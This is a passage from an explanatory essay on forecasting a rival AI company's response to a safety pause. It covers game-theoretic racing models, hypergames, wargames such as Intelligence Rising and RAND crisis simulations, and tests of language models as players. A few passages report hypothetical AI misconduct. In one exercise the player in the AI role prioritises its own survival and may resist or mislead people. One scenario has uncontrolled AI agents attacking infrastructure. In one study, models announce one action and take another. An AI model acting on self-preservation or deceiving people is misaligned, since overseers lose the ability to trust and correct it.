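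That answer is very sensitive to A's beliefs about B. If A shifts 2.4 percentage points of probability from the commercial type to the conditional cooperator, the value of the delay rises to zero, and a shift of ten points raises it to +0.64. Two analysts who agree about everything except whether B is 30 or 35 percent likely to be a conditional cooperator will give A's board opposite advice.

A therefore has a lot to gain from finding out what type B is. If A learned this before deciding, it would delay only against a conditional cooperator, which would be worth an average of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) explains how to update such probabilities as the opponent acts, including the probabilities of different ways it might be making decisions.

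A could try a two-week delay first. Matching it would set B back only a little, so suppose the chance of a match is 40 percent for a commercial rival, 90 percent for a conditional cooperator, and zero for a rival that never stops. The overall chance of a match is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 47 percent. If B matches, the probability that it is a conditional cooperator rises to 0.27/0.47, about 57 percent, and the three-month delay is worth about 2.4. If B doesn't match, that probability falls to about 6 percent and A should drop the three-month delay.

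A commercial B that understood the test might pass it to tempt A into a longer delay. If it matched as often as a conditional cooperator, a match would rule out only the type that never stops. The three-month delay would then be worth 0.75, which is still better than nothing but a much weaker reason to delay.

### A rival that never stops

Even a small chance that a rival will never stop can prevent two companies from stopping when both want to. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard.

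In this model, each firm races at full speed until it stops for good, whereas firms in the racing and pacing model can slow down and speed up again. A firm that has stopped keeps earning profits from the technology it already has, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, stopping is easy. Past a certain level of danger, a firm racing alone prefers to stop, so the first to stop can count on the other to follow.

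Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and the possibility that either firm is a "crazy type" that never stops. They use *trust* to mean the probability that the rival is rational.

In their numerical example, a firm that now earns profits at a rate of 1 gets a total value of 10 if both firms stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. The outcome depends on trust. When news of a stop takes two units of time on average, the formulas give these three zones:

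- Below about 9 percent trust, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, there are two equilibria. Rational firms either all stop immediately or never stop.
- Above about 17 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this falls quickly as trust rises. At 50 percent trust, it is at most about 4 percent.

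Faster news may not help, because it tempts a firm to race on past the agreed date until it has proof that its rival has stopped. The firm loses nothing by waiting if the rival turns out to be crazy, and waiting is less dangerous the sooner the proof arrives. The table shows the value of each choice when the rival has about an 8.3 percent chance of being rational. The first two columns of values assume that a rational rival stops now, and the third assumes that it stops only after hearing that the firm has stopped.

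| Average delay before news arrives | Stop now | Race until the news arrives | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3.3** | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| **1** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **0.5** | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news is slow, a firm that expects its rival to stop now will stop too, because stopping is worth 1.51 and waiting for proof is worth 1.45. When the delay falls to 1, waiting is worth more, so neither firm would stop on the agreed date. Stopping first is also worse than never stopping, so both firms race to ruin. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival soon follows. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint stopping fails once the average delay drops below about 2.3, and that stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56.

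Even then, at a delay of 0.5, the result guarantees only about a 10 percent chance that two rational firms will eventually stop racing.

Trust as low as 8 percent can be enough for firms to stop only because racing is so dangerous in this example. If one unit of time is a year, firms that keep racing have a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. If the danger were smaller, racing would be worth more and the firms would need more trust to stop. Stopping is permanent in the model, whereas Company A can resume after three months, so it risks less by stopping first.

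A shouldn't treat B as 80 percent trustworthy in Fudenberg and Koh's sense just because it gave B a 20 percent chance of being the type that never stops. Their rational firms would all follow a rival that stopped, while the commercial type in A's model of B matches only one delay in ten.

If A pushes for inspections, it needs to know how fast they would be. Inspections that cut the delay from three years to one could destroy an agreement that would have worked without them, at least at low levels of trust.

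### When the two sides see different games

All these models assume that both sides know which moves are possible. The British researcher Peter Bennett developed a way to drop this assumption. In 1977, he coined the term *hypergame* for a conflict in which each party plays the game it believes it is in. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015) explain in *Hypergame Theory* that a party may be wrong about what the others want, what they can do, or even who the players are.

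The analyst writes down one game for each party and works out what that party would do in it. The actual outcome is the combination of those choices, and it may be one that no party expected. Hypergame analysts usually rank outcomes instead of giving them numerical payoffs.

Bennett and his colleague Malcolm Dando first applied the idea to the fall of France in 1940. French commanders largely dismissed the possibility of a major armoured attack through the Ardennes forest, so the game they prepared for did not include it. Bennett called this kind of result a *strategic surprise*. A would suffer one if it planned for B to match, ignore or exploit its delay, but B instead bought the company that supplies A's chips.

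Two sides can also agree about the moves but misjudge each other's motives. In *The arms race as a hypergame*, Bennett and Dando (1982) considered the possibility that each side in the nuclear arms race was acting mainly out of genuine fear of the other, and asked why such distrust is so hard to break.

Suppose A and B both have the assurance payoffs from the start of the analysis, so each would pause if the other did. But each believes that the other has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will race whatever happens. A expects to get 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it races. B reasons the same way. Each gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had paused, and each sees the other race, as it expected.

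Neither company has any reason to change its mind. A could watch B race for years and learn nothing about whether B would have stopped. According to *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018), a key result of the theory is that mistaken beliefs can be stable when they lead everybody to behave as the others predict.

A could find out by pausing where B can see it. B would then see A make a move that B had ruled out, and if B really has the assurance payoffs, it will pause too. As with any visible pause at these payoffs, the experiment is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that it has misjudged B. Kovach and colleagues describe later research on such exploratory moves in repeated games. If only one side explores, play reaches an outcome that is rational for that side, but if both explore at once, play may cycle.

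A false belief about an opponent can also become true when someone acts on it. Bennett and others modelled football hooliganism in Britain in the late 1970s as a hypergame between fans and the authorities. Authorities who expected trouble took tougher measures, and fans who had been treated as hooligans began to act like them. Bennett and others recommended tolerance. The same could happen to A and B if A responds to B's harmless hiring round as though it were a raid.

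Hypergames can also explain decisions that look foolish. Giesen and Bennett (1979), in *Aristotle's fallacy*, studied an oil-shipping dispute that, according to Kovach and colleagues, nearly bankrupted the tanker owner Aristotle Onassis in 1954. Decisions that seemed irrational in an ordinary game made sense once the analysts allowed for what each party knew.

The weakness of these cases is that the analysts already knew the outcomes. Almost any decision looks rational if the analyst can choose what the decision-maker believed. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, note that the method began as a way to analyse conflicts after the fact. They reviewed 49 newer studies, in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics, and found that practical applications often simplified the theory heavily.

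Planners who want to exploit an opponent's blind spot also have to consider that it may not be blind. Russell Vane, who extended the theory around 2000, proposed reducing a plan's expected value by the chance *g* of being outguessed:

adjusted value = *E* − (*E* − *G*) × *g*

Here *E* is the plan's value if the planner has predicted the opponent correctly, and *G* is its value if the opponent finds the best counter. Suppose A has a plan worth 5 if B overlooks that A's biggest contracts come up for renewal during the delay, but 1 if B notices. A safer plan is worth 3 either way, so the first plan is better only if the chance that B notices is below one half.

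### The cost in extra judgements

Modelling opponents more realistically requires more estimates. Banks and colleagues count four sets of judgements for a standard game, covering each side's values and each side's view of how likely the outcomes are. A level-1 analysis requires five sets, a level-2 analysis seven, and each further level adds two. A standard game also treats its four sets as known facts, whereas most of those in the level-1 and higher analyses are probability distributions over things the opponent has never disclosed.

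A's table needed only nine probabilities for B's replies because A grouped the replies into three categories. Using the 12 combinations of B's options listed earlier would have required 36, and few people at A could justify setting one of them at 0.04 rather than 0.07.

This reasoning also has no natural stopping point. To predict B, A has to consider what B thinks A will do, which depends on what B thinks A thinks about B, and so on. Banks and colleagues recommend stopping when the analyst has no more information and treating the remaining possibilities as equally likely. But "equally likely" is also a guess, and it affects every estimate built on it. Another approach, the *mirror equilibrium*, requires the two sides' beliefs to be consistent with each other, which brings back some of the mutual understanding that the method was supposed to do without.

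The final number can look far more exact than the guesses behind it. The most important input to A's −0.20, for example, is a hunch about B's character. When an analyst can put bounds on a quantity but can't justify assigning it probabilities, *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* proposes combining level-k reasoning with *robust optimisation*, which looks for a plan that does well across the whole range between those bounds.

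Suppose A is willing to say only that B is between 20 and 40 percent likely to be a conditional cooperator, with the chance that B never stops fixed at 20 percent. The delay is then worth between −1.04 and +0.64, so A can't tell from the analysis whether to delay. But A could change the plan by using long contracts and retention bonuses to reduce its loss when B exploits the delay. If these halved the loss from 6 to 3, the delay would be worth between +0.04 and +1.54, before subtracting the cost of the measures. Unless that cost outweighed the gain, A could go ahead without a more precise estimate of how likely B is to cooperate.

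Tests of adversarial risk analysis have so far relied heavily on simulation. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), for example, applies it to convoys choosing routes through a city during an insurgency, where an opponent can make some routes worse. The traveller starts with probabilities for the opponent's type and updates them along the way. The method gave her an advantage, but the simulated opponent knew all the payoffs and costs, which makes it much simpler to model than Company B.

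### The game theorists' reply

Game theorists can answer that they dealt with much of this long ago. In 1967, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players don't know each other's payoffs. Each player knows its own *type* and assigns probabilities to the possible types of the others. Each type then chooses its best response. Company A's table, with its three types of rival, is close to such a game.

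Banks and colleagues accept part of this reply. They show that adversarial risk analysis and Harsanyi's approach lead to the same choice when the opponent sees the planner's move before responding. A's delay is such a case, so a game theorist with A's beliefs about B would also calculate −0.20. Banks and colleagues argue that adversarial risk analysis still helps because it gives analysts a procedure for choosing the opponent's possible types and their probabilities, which Harsanyi's approach takes as given.

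The two approaches can give different answers when both sides move at once. Harsanyi's approach then normally requires a *common prior*, meaning that the players start from the same probabilities for each other's types and all know this. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the planner's own beliefs. Harsanyi objected to an earlier version of this idea in 1982, arguing that a player who assigns any probabilities it likes to a rival's moves ignores what the rival's rationality implies about them. His objection is strongest when the opponent is an experienced poker player or a bidder in a familiar kind of auction, and weaker when it is a company that has never faced a rival's pause.

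Yasuo Sasaki and Kyoichi Kijima make a similar claim about hypergames, arguing that any hypergame can be rewritten as one of Harsanyi's games. Kovach and colleagues reply that the proposed method has limits and doesn't support such a broad claim. An analyst has to think of B buying A's chip supplier before giving a small probability to a type of B that does so.

*Racing to Ruin* itself uses a game with types and assumes a common prior, meaning that both firms agree on the chance that a rival is crazy and each knows that the other agrees. A and B might not agree. For example, A could think there is a 20 percent chance that B will never stop, while B believes A puts the chance at 60 percent and so expects A's delay to be a bluff. Adversarial risk analysis lets A include that possibility in its forecast, but A then has to estimate what B believes about A's beliefs.

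## Acting out the response in wargames

In a *wargame*, people play the parties to a contest and make their decisions. Nobody has to work out on paper what Company B believes about Company A's beliefs, because the people playing B form their own beliefs from what they see A do. In the army staff's action-and-reaction drill, by contrast, the same officers choose both sides' moves and know both sides' plans.

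### Building the game

Suppose A wants to try out its three-month delay before announcing it. It puts three people in one room to play A's board, three in another to play B and two in a third to play the government. Each team gets a written brief with its aims, its resources and what it knows. According to B's brief, B has nine months of cash and its largest investor wants a release by autumn. According to A's brief, the board will accept six more weeks of delay if the safety work runs late. Neither team sees the other's brief.

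Each turn stands for a month. The teams write down their moves without seeing anyone else's. An umpire then decides what happened and tells each team only what it would have learned. If B tries to hire ten of A's engineers in a game with strict rules, the umpire uses a table to determine the result. In a looser game, B's players argue that the engineers are bored, and A's players argue that they are loyal. The umpire puts the chance of success at 60 percent and rolls a ten-sided die, and B succeeds on a 1 to 6.

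In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues describe open-ended wargames in which players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose the outcomes. Players can make moves that nobody wrote into the rules, but the results also depend on the adjudicators' opinions, which they often form in a minute while other players wait.

After the last turn, the players read each other's briefs and explain their decisions. B's team might say that it sped up in the second month because A had kept renting computers, which looked like preparation for a secret run. Even if the real B would never think that, A has learned that its announcement allows this reading, and it can explain what the computers are for.

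*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes games ranging from short decision games that take an hour or two, to tabletop exercises that need more preparation, to full-scale wargames that last days and can take a year to plan.

### Playing the opponent

The people playing B need to know how B makes decisions, including who can overrule the chief executive, how fast the board can act, and what B can find out about its rivals. They must not know A's plan, except for the parts B would discover. They also need to know they are allowed to win, since a team that suspects it is meant to lose will stop looking for good moves.

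A's own safety researchers would be a poor choice to play B. They would probably act as if B shared their fears, just as the Marine lieutenants played the guerrillas with Marine habits. Besides a former B employee, A could ask someone who has raised money from B's investors.

### One game or forty

A single game can reveal a move that A had overlooked. If B's team buys A's chip supplier, for example, A can look into that risk immediately, even if the players were unusual. But A needs many games to find out whether something changes B's behaviour.

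Suppose A wants to know whether inviting inspectors makes B more likely to match the delay. It runs one game with inspectors, in which B matches, and one without, in which B doesn't. If B's players match half the time whatever A does, this would still happen one time in four. Twenty games of each kind would give much better evidence, because if inspectors made no difference, the chance that B would match at least seven more times in the games with inspectors is only about 2 percent. A would also have to keep the briefs and umpires the same and assign players to the two versions at random. Few sponsors can afford forty games with senior people, so most wargames are used to explore possible responses rather than to test what causes them.

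### Results that the sponsor did not want

In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two war games, Sigma I-64 in April and Sigma II-64 in September, to explore whether bombing North Vietnam could make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Senior officials took part, including McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. The team playing North Vietnam did not back down under the bombing, and the American team faced pressure to escalate further. The United States still began sustained bombing in March 1965 and landed Marines the same month, and North Vietnam kept fighting.

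The games had been broadly right, but an official who favoured bombing could reasonably object that American players had chosen Hanoi's replies and American umpires had judged the damage. Two games could not settle how much punishment the real government in Hanoi would accept. But they did show that the plan depended on Hanoi giving in, and that officials needed a better reason to expect it to.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was far larger, with about 13,500 participants and a cost of about $250 million. The US Joint Forces Command wanted to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side. He expected the Americans to intercept his radio traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. When the American fleet came near, he struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 warships in the simulation.

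The controllers refloated the fleet and continued because real troops were waiting to carry out their parts of the exercise. But they also restricted what Van Riper's forces could do, including how they used their air defences. He gave up command partway through and later complained that the exercise had followed a script.

Restarting a game is a sensible way to get more out of it, but if the opponent is restricted until the plan works, the later turns can't count as evidence for the plan. The sinkings depended on how a computer modelled missiles and ship defences, so they were a reason to examine those assumptions rather than proof that the fleet was doomed. If A's delay collapses in the second turn because B has hired half the safety team, A can restart with retention bonuses in place but shouldn't bar B from hiring.

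Before the game, A could also write down which results would make it redesign the delay. Its executives would then find it harder to dismiss the players who beat them as unrealistic.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and James Fox developed at British universities. Their study draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

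Two of the teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn stands for two years. A team picks up to two policy actions, in its own words, and divides its research effort among the branches of a technology tree. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator uses scores for budget and for military, cyber and diplomatic strength to help decide what succeeds. The top of the tree is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

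Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from think tanks, university courses, AI companies and elsewhere. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many players already knew the arguments for caution.

No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Players representing companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered. They put most of their research into capabilities, then rushed to add the missing safety work near the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

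The players' roles seem to have outweighed their own opinions. This supports the idea that a company full of worried people can still race, but the game's format also encouraged racing. Teams had victory conditions, and several often reached the final technology together on the last turn. At that point, players had no later rounds in which restraint could help them, and they knew that no one would actually die from a bad dice roll.

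If each team had a 7 percent chance of choosing to delay, 40 independent teams would still all refuse about one time in 20. That 7 percent would apply only to further games with the same rules and similar players, and would not give the probability that a real company will deploy an unsafe system.

A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated. In the study's example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier until the safety research is complete, then secretly advances it anyway.

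Reporting that "at least one" team cheated makes cooperation look weaker than it may have been. If four teams sign an agreement and each independently has an 80 percent chance of complying, at least one will cheat 59 percent of the time. The secret question also reminds every team that it could cheat, which a real government might not consider every month.

Outcomes were better when teams paused development earlier, before reaching the most advanced systems. This gave them time to check safety, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that it often prevented a catastrophe, though they call such pauses perhaps less realistic. Last-minute negotiations usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept, and hurried agreements often ended in cyberattacks or military conflict. The best results came from trust built over years, followed by treaties with strong verification.

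In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Most racing models in this field leave out this move because they only let the trailing side race or pause. Theft of model weights or research secrets was also among the most common events. If a developer pauses with poor security, a rival may therefore steal its unreleased work and continue it. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the other side more hostile.

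The facilitators came to believe that an agreement must guarantee the losing side's independence, or that side will have reason to attack. This guarantee is the political counterpart of giving the loser a share of the prize, which also makes restraint easier in the mathematical models.

The game's design partly explains some of the patterns. Governments in the game mostly reacted late, but the designers had built it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, though progress since then has been closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

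Most portrayals of China came from European and North American players, who usually made its government at least as careful about safety as the American one. This is better evidence of how such players imagine the Chinese government than of how it would act. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people designed the game, ran it, and wrote about it. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. They discussed their games with each other throughout, so their three accounts aren't independent. Their players came mainly through word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI. The game left small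 start-ups out of the main story, although such companies were producing many of the leading systems by 2024.

### Playing out a pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its forecast of very rapid AI progress. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with a dozen players. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

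Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. When someone plays the AI, the other players must also predict its response, since a pause can fail if the AI resists or misleads people. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be, so a game in which people defeat the AI is weak evidence that they could defeat a superintelligence in reality.

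*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in 2026, calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, according to Semafor. Players have tried two versions of the exercise in which one government badly wants a pause.

| | Washington seeks the pause | Beijing seeks the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **What the brief changes** | The US leadership is more worried and more competent than the designers expect | China's leadership is worried and competent, and also rejects American dominance |
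| **What it can offer** | A share of a future that the US would probably have controlled | Very little that the US wants |
| **Result** | The pause succeeds and the humans win easily | No pause, and the AIs win easily |

In the American version, China expected to lose the race, so almost any deal that gave it a share was an improvement. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the Chinese version, the United States and its leading company did not fear losing control of AI, and China had no way to make them stop.

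The comparison suggests that a trailing party will find it hard to start a pause by asking for one, which fits the models in which the leader's choice depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. But each version was played only once. The AI's goals were also drawn at random and could be aligned, misaligned or mixed, so luck may explain some of the difference. The Chinese version began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The American version assumed a government that was already willing to lead, which is the hardest thing for supporters of a pause to achieve.

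### Governments in a crisis

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of the aftermath of an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". For two hours, 10 to 16 participants play senior US officials who must advise the president. A cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

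The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. Quick disclosure by a developer whose system has caused harm could therefore keep a government from retaliating against the wrong country, as well as inform regulators.

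Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in a companion report, describe six runs of "Two Moonshots". Players learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year. Then an American company claimed to have achieved this and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Officials' responses to the same news depended on whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage.

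RAND repeats each scenario with different groups because nobody knows which kind of expertise will matter. The makeup of its four Robot Insurgency groups varied a lot. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and 11 of them were in the last group, which had no analysts. In the third group, 11 of 12 participants were analysts. The team also changed the scenario slightly between runs. The runs are therefore better for collecting recurring concerns than for measuring how often officials would choose a particular policy.

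These exercises also have no team playing China or the AI. The facilitator reveals a prepared second turn regardless of what the players recommended in the first. The exercises can help a developer anticipate how the US government would first react, but not how China would respond to that reaction.

A game can influence policy quickly when its result suits the sponsor. On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a half-day cyber-defence exercise. Its stated purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI agents, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that within days the Army was considering giving such agents more autonomy in wartime. That may be the right policy, but the exercise put players in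 a dire attack set in 2027, which makes human approval look slow, and several of the participating companies sell AI. A second game in which the agents made a serious mistake would have tested the idea better.

### Language models as players

A language model can play B at any hour and for little money, so A could run thousands of games instead of one. Researchers have started to compare how language models and people behave in these games.

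The National Security Institute at George Mason University gave a human national security council and an AI one the same crisis over Taiwan. The AI offered a wide range of organised options, including some the humans had not considered. The institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the human players said afterwards they would probably have considered these options, and often adopted them, if an adviser had raised them. The AI also ignored some questions and answered others only partly. A could use a model this way before its own game to generate moves to show the umpire, without relying on it to choose among them.

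Language models have caused the most concern when they choose a player's actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which models controlled eight imaginary nations. The simulations began at peace, during an invasion or after a cyberattack. In every scenario, the models escalated at first, built up arms, and never de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Some turned to nuclear weapons suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when. If A had used such a model to play B, A might have mistaken the model's aggression for evidence that B would exploit any delay.

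More recent experiments give the models more room to bluff. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear-crisis games, six for each pair and one for each model against itself. Both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these options, without numbers ranking their severity. Each could also announce one action and take another, as a company can announce a pause and continue in secret. Only models played, so the games can't show whether people would have made the same choices.

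*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with human participants in the same simulations. In one about Taiwan, the player for the United States picks from a menu of options that an instructor has ranked by severity. Cutting exports of chip technology to China by 10 percent counts as medium, cutting them by half as medium to high, and stopping them completely as high. The ranking lets researchers see whether a model takes more risk than a person in the same role, but the menu limits both to moves that somebody else thought of.

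Before relying on a model to play B, A would have to calibrate it in this way. Suppose A gives a model 50 past business decisions in which one company slowed down and a rival had to respond. The model exploits the slowdown in 30 cases, while the real rivals did so in 15. A then knows the model is too aggressive and can change its instructions or discount its choices. Running the model 10,000 times without calibrating it would give a more precise result with the same bias.

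Where possible, a model's choices in a wargame have to be compared with real decisions. Human players also know that nothing is at stake, so a model that matches them perfectly may have learned only how people play wargames. AI companies have so far paused only a few times, and newer models may have been trained on accounts of every pause, so a model that appears to predict OpenAI's August 2026 pause could be repeating its training data.

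## How well the methods predict real decisions

In 1999 the New Zealand government was splitting up its state electricity generator, and a private competitor, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new companies would behave in the wholesale market. Its executives played the new companies' managers in trading simulations, but ignored the results because they were so unexpected. They then tried game theory, which a Contact manager later described as no help at all. He said the simulations had already predicted what happened, and that Contact suffered for ignoring them.

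Kesten Green, then a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, searched for evidence that game theorists can predict real conflicts and wrote to 474 addresses, mostly of game theorists, to ask for it. He found opinions but no direct comparison with other methods, so he ran one himself and described it in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002).

### Eight conflicts and a list of answers

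Green described real disputes to people who didn't know how they had ended, and gave them a list of possible decisions. Game theorists and one set of students read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Other students acted out the dispute in groups. Each student took one role and negotiated, usually for up to an hour, and the group's decision was its forecast.

One dispute was between the owners and players of America's National Football League, over the players' share of revenue. The forecasters had four options:

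- a long strike, in which the players would miss at least half of the regular season's games
- a medium strike, affecting less than half of those games
- a short strike, affecting only preseason games
- no strike

The players went on strike for most of the season. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, but students who only read the description were right 13 percent of the time. Of the 17 game theorists, 15 expected a strike, but they split evenly over its length, so only five were right. Six of the ten role-playing groups reached the correct outcome, a long strike.

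In the 2002 study, 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts for six conflicts and were right 37 percent of the time. Students using their own judgement were right 28 percent of the time, and role-players 64 percent. Commentators suggested that other conflicts might suit game theory better. For the follow-up, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green looked up the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to predict and added three cases, including a takeover battle and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over Euphrates water. He dropped one old case because its parties never met. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in the follow-up.

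| Conflict | Random guess | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch artists' protest over state support** | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| **Football pay dispute** | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| **Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets** | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| **Telephone company takeover** | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| **Steelmaker's investment in new plants** | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
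| **Employee's grievance over pay** | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| **Euphrates water dispute** | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| **Nurses' pay dispute** | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages cover 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, 354 by students using their judgement and 105 by groups of role-players. Before hearing about the research, 77 people, including academics and police educators, guessed how accurate each method would be. Their median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players.

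Running several groups improved accuracy further. The role-players' most common decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. More groups would probably not have changed the result in the eighth conflict, the artists' protest, because most groups chose a wrong answer.

In the dropped case, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product, with no customers or regulators in the room. Game theorists were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for role-players and 34 percent for students judging alone. The case matters for Company A because Company B's board might also settle its reply to A's delay without speaking to A. B's decision would then be more like the drug company's than like a pay negotiation, so role-playing's advantage over game theory may be smaller there than 62 to 31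 percent.

### Was the test fair to game theory?

Green emailed 558 experts to get his first 21 participants. Participants spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. Five economics students who had studied game theory read the experts' explanations and rated how far each expert had applied the theory, giving an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

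Green replied that he was testing what game theorists do when given a practical problem. Experts who had more experience or spent longer on their forecasts were no more accurate. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory did better, at 48 percent against 33 percent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2005 he accepted that formal game theory, as opposed to the knowledge of game theorists, remained untested. His results are therefore a good reason for Company A not to pay a game theorist for an afternoon's opinion, but they are much weaker evidence about a model that somebody has spent months fitting to B's finances.

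Eight conflicts is also a small sample. If game theorists and role-players were equally good, role-players would have about a 1 in 256 chance of predicting better in all eight, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the choice of conflicts explains the result. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, J. Scott Armstrong (2002), a forecasting researcher and not the Armstrong who modelled AI races, checked whether the conflicts were unusually hard to judge. He found that role-playing cut errors about equally in the easier and harder cases. He also removed the conflicts one at a time, and role-playing stayed well ahead.

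Armstrong was not a neutral referee, since he had collected most of the role-playing results for four of the original six conflicts. With the editor's permission, he had also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green gave reasonable answers to the reviewers' substantive concerns. Green tested the pay grievance material on 50 student role-players before using it, which may have made that case easier to act out.

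Green changed names in many of the descriptions so that participants wouldn't recognise the cases, which removed any advantage an expert might have had from knowing the real people. He also wrote most of the answer lists after the conflicts were over, so the true outcome was always among the choices. Company A's own list may leave out B's real reply.

Scoring answers against a fixed list also counts a near miss as a complete failure. A union leader told to expect a "medium strike" would have been much better prepared than one told to expect "no strike". Green therefore asked five people to rate how useful each answer would have been as a forecast. Role-players' answers averaged 6.6 out of 10 and game theorists' averaged 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for choosing at random.

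In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green called for game theorists to repeat his study, but later tests of role-playing on real conflicts seem to have come mainly from him and Armstrong. *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012) compared groups with and without assigned roles, but the groups were forecasting sales, not an opponent's decisions. *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (Erev, Roth and colleagues, 2007) picked laboratory games at random and tested how closely theories matched people's play. Random selection prevents researchers from choosing games that favour one theory, a safeguard that Green's collection of conflicts lacks.

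### Thinking like the opponent, and remembering similar cases

Acting out roles takes several people and at least an hour. It is easier for one analyst to imagine being the opponent. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this easier method on nine conflicts with 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates. The naval students predicted the decisions correctly 31 percent of the time and the undergraduates 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

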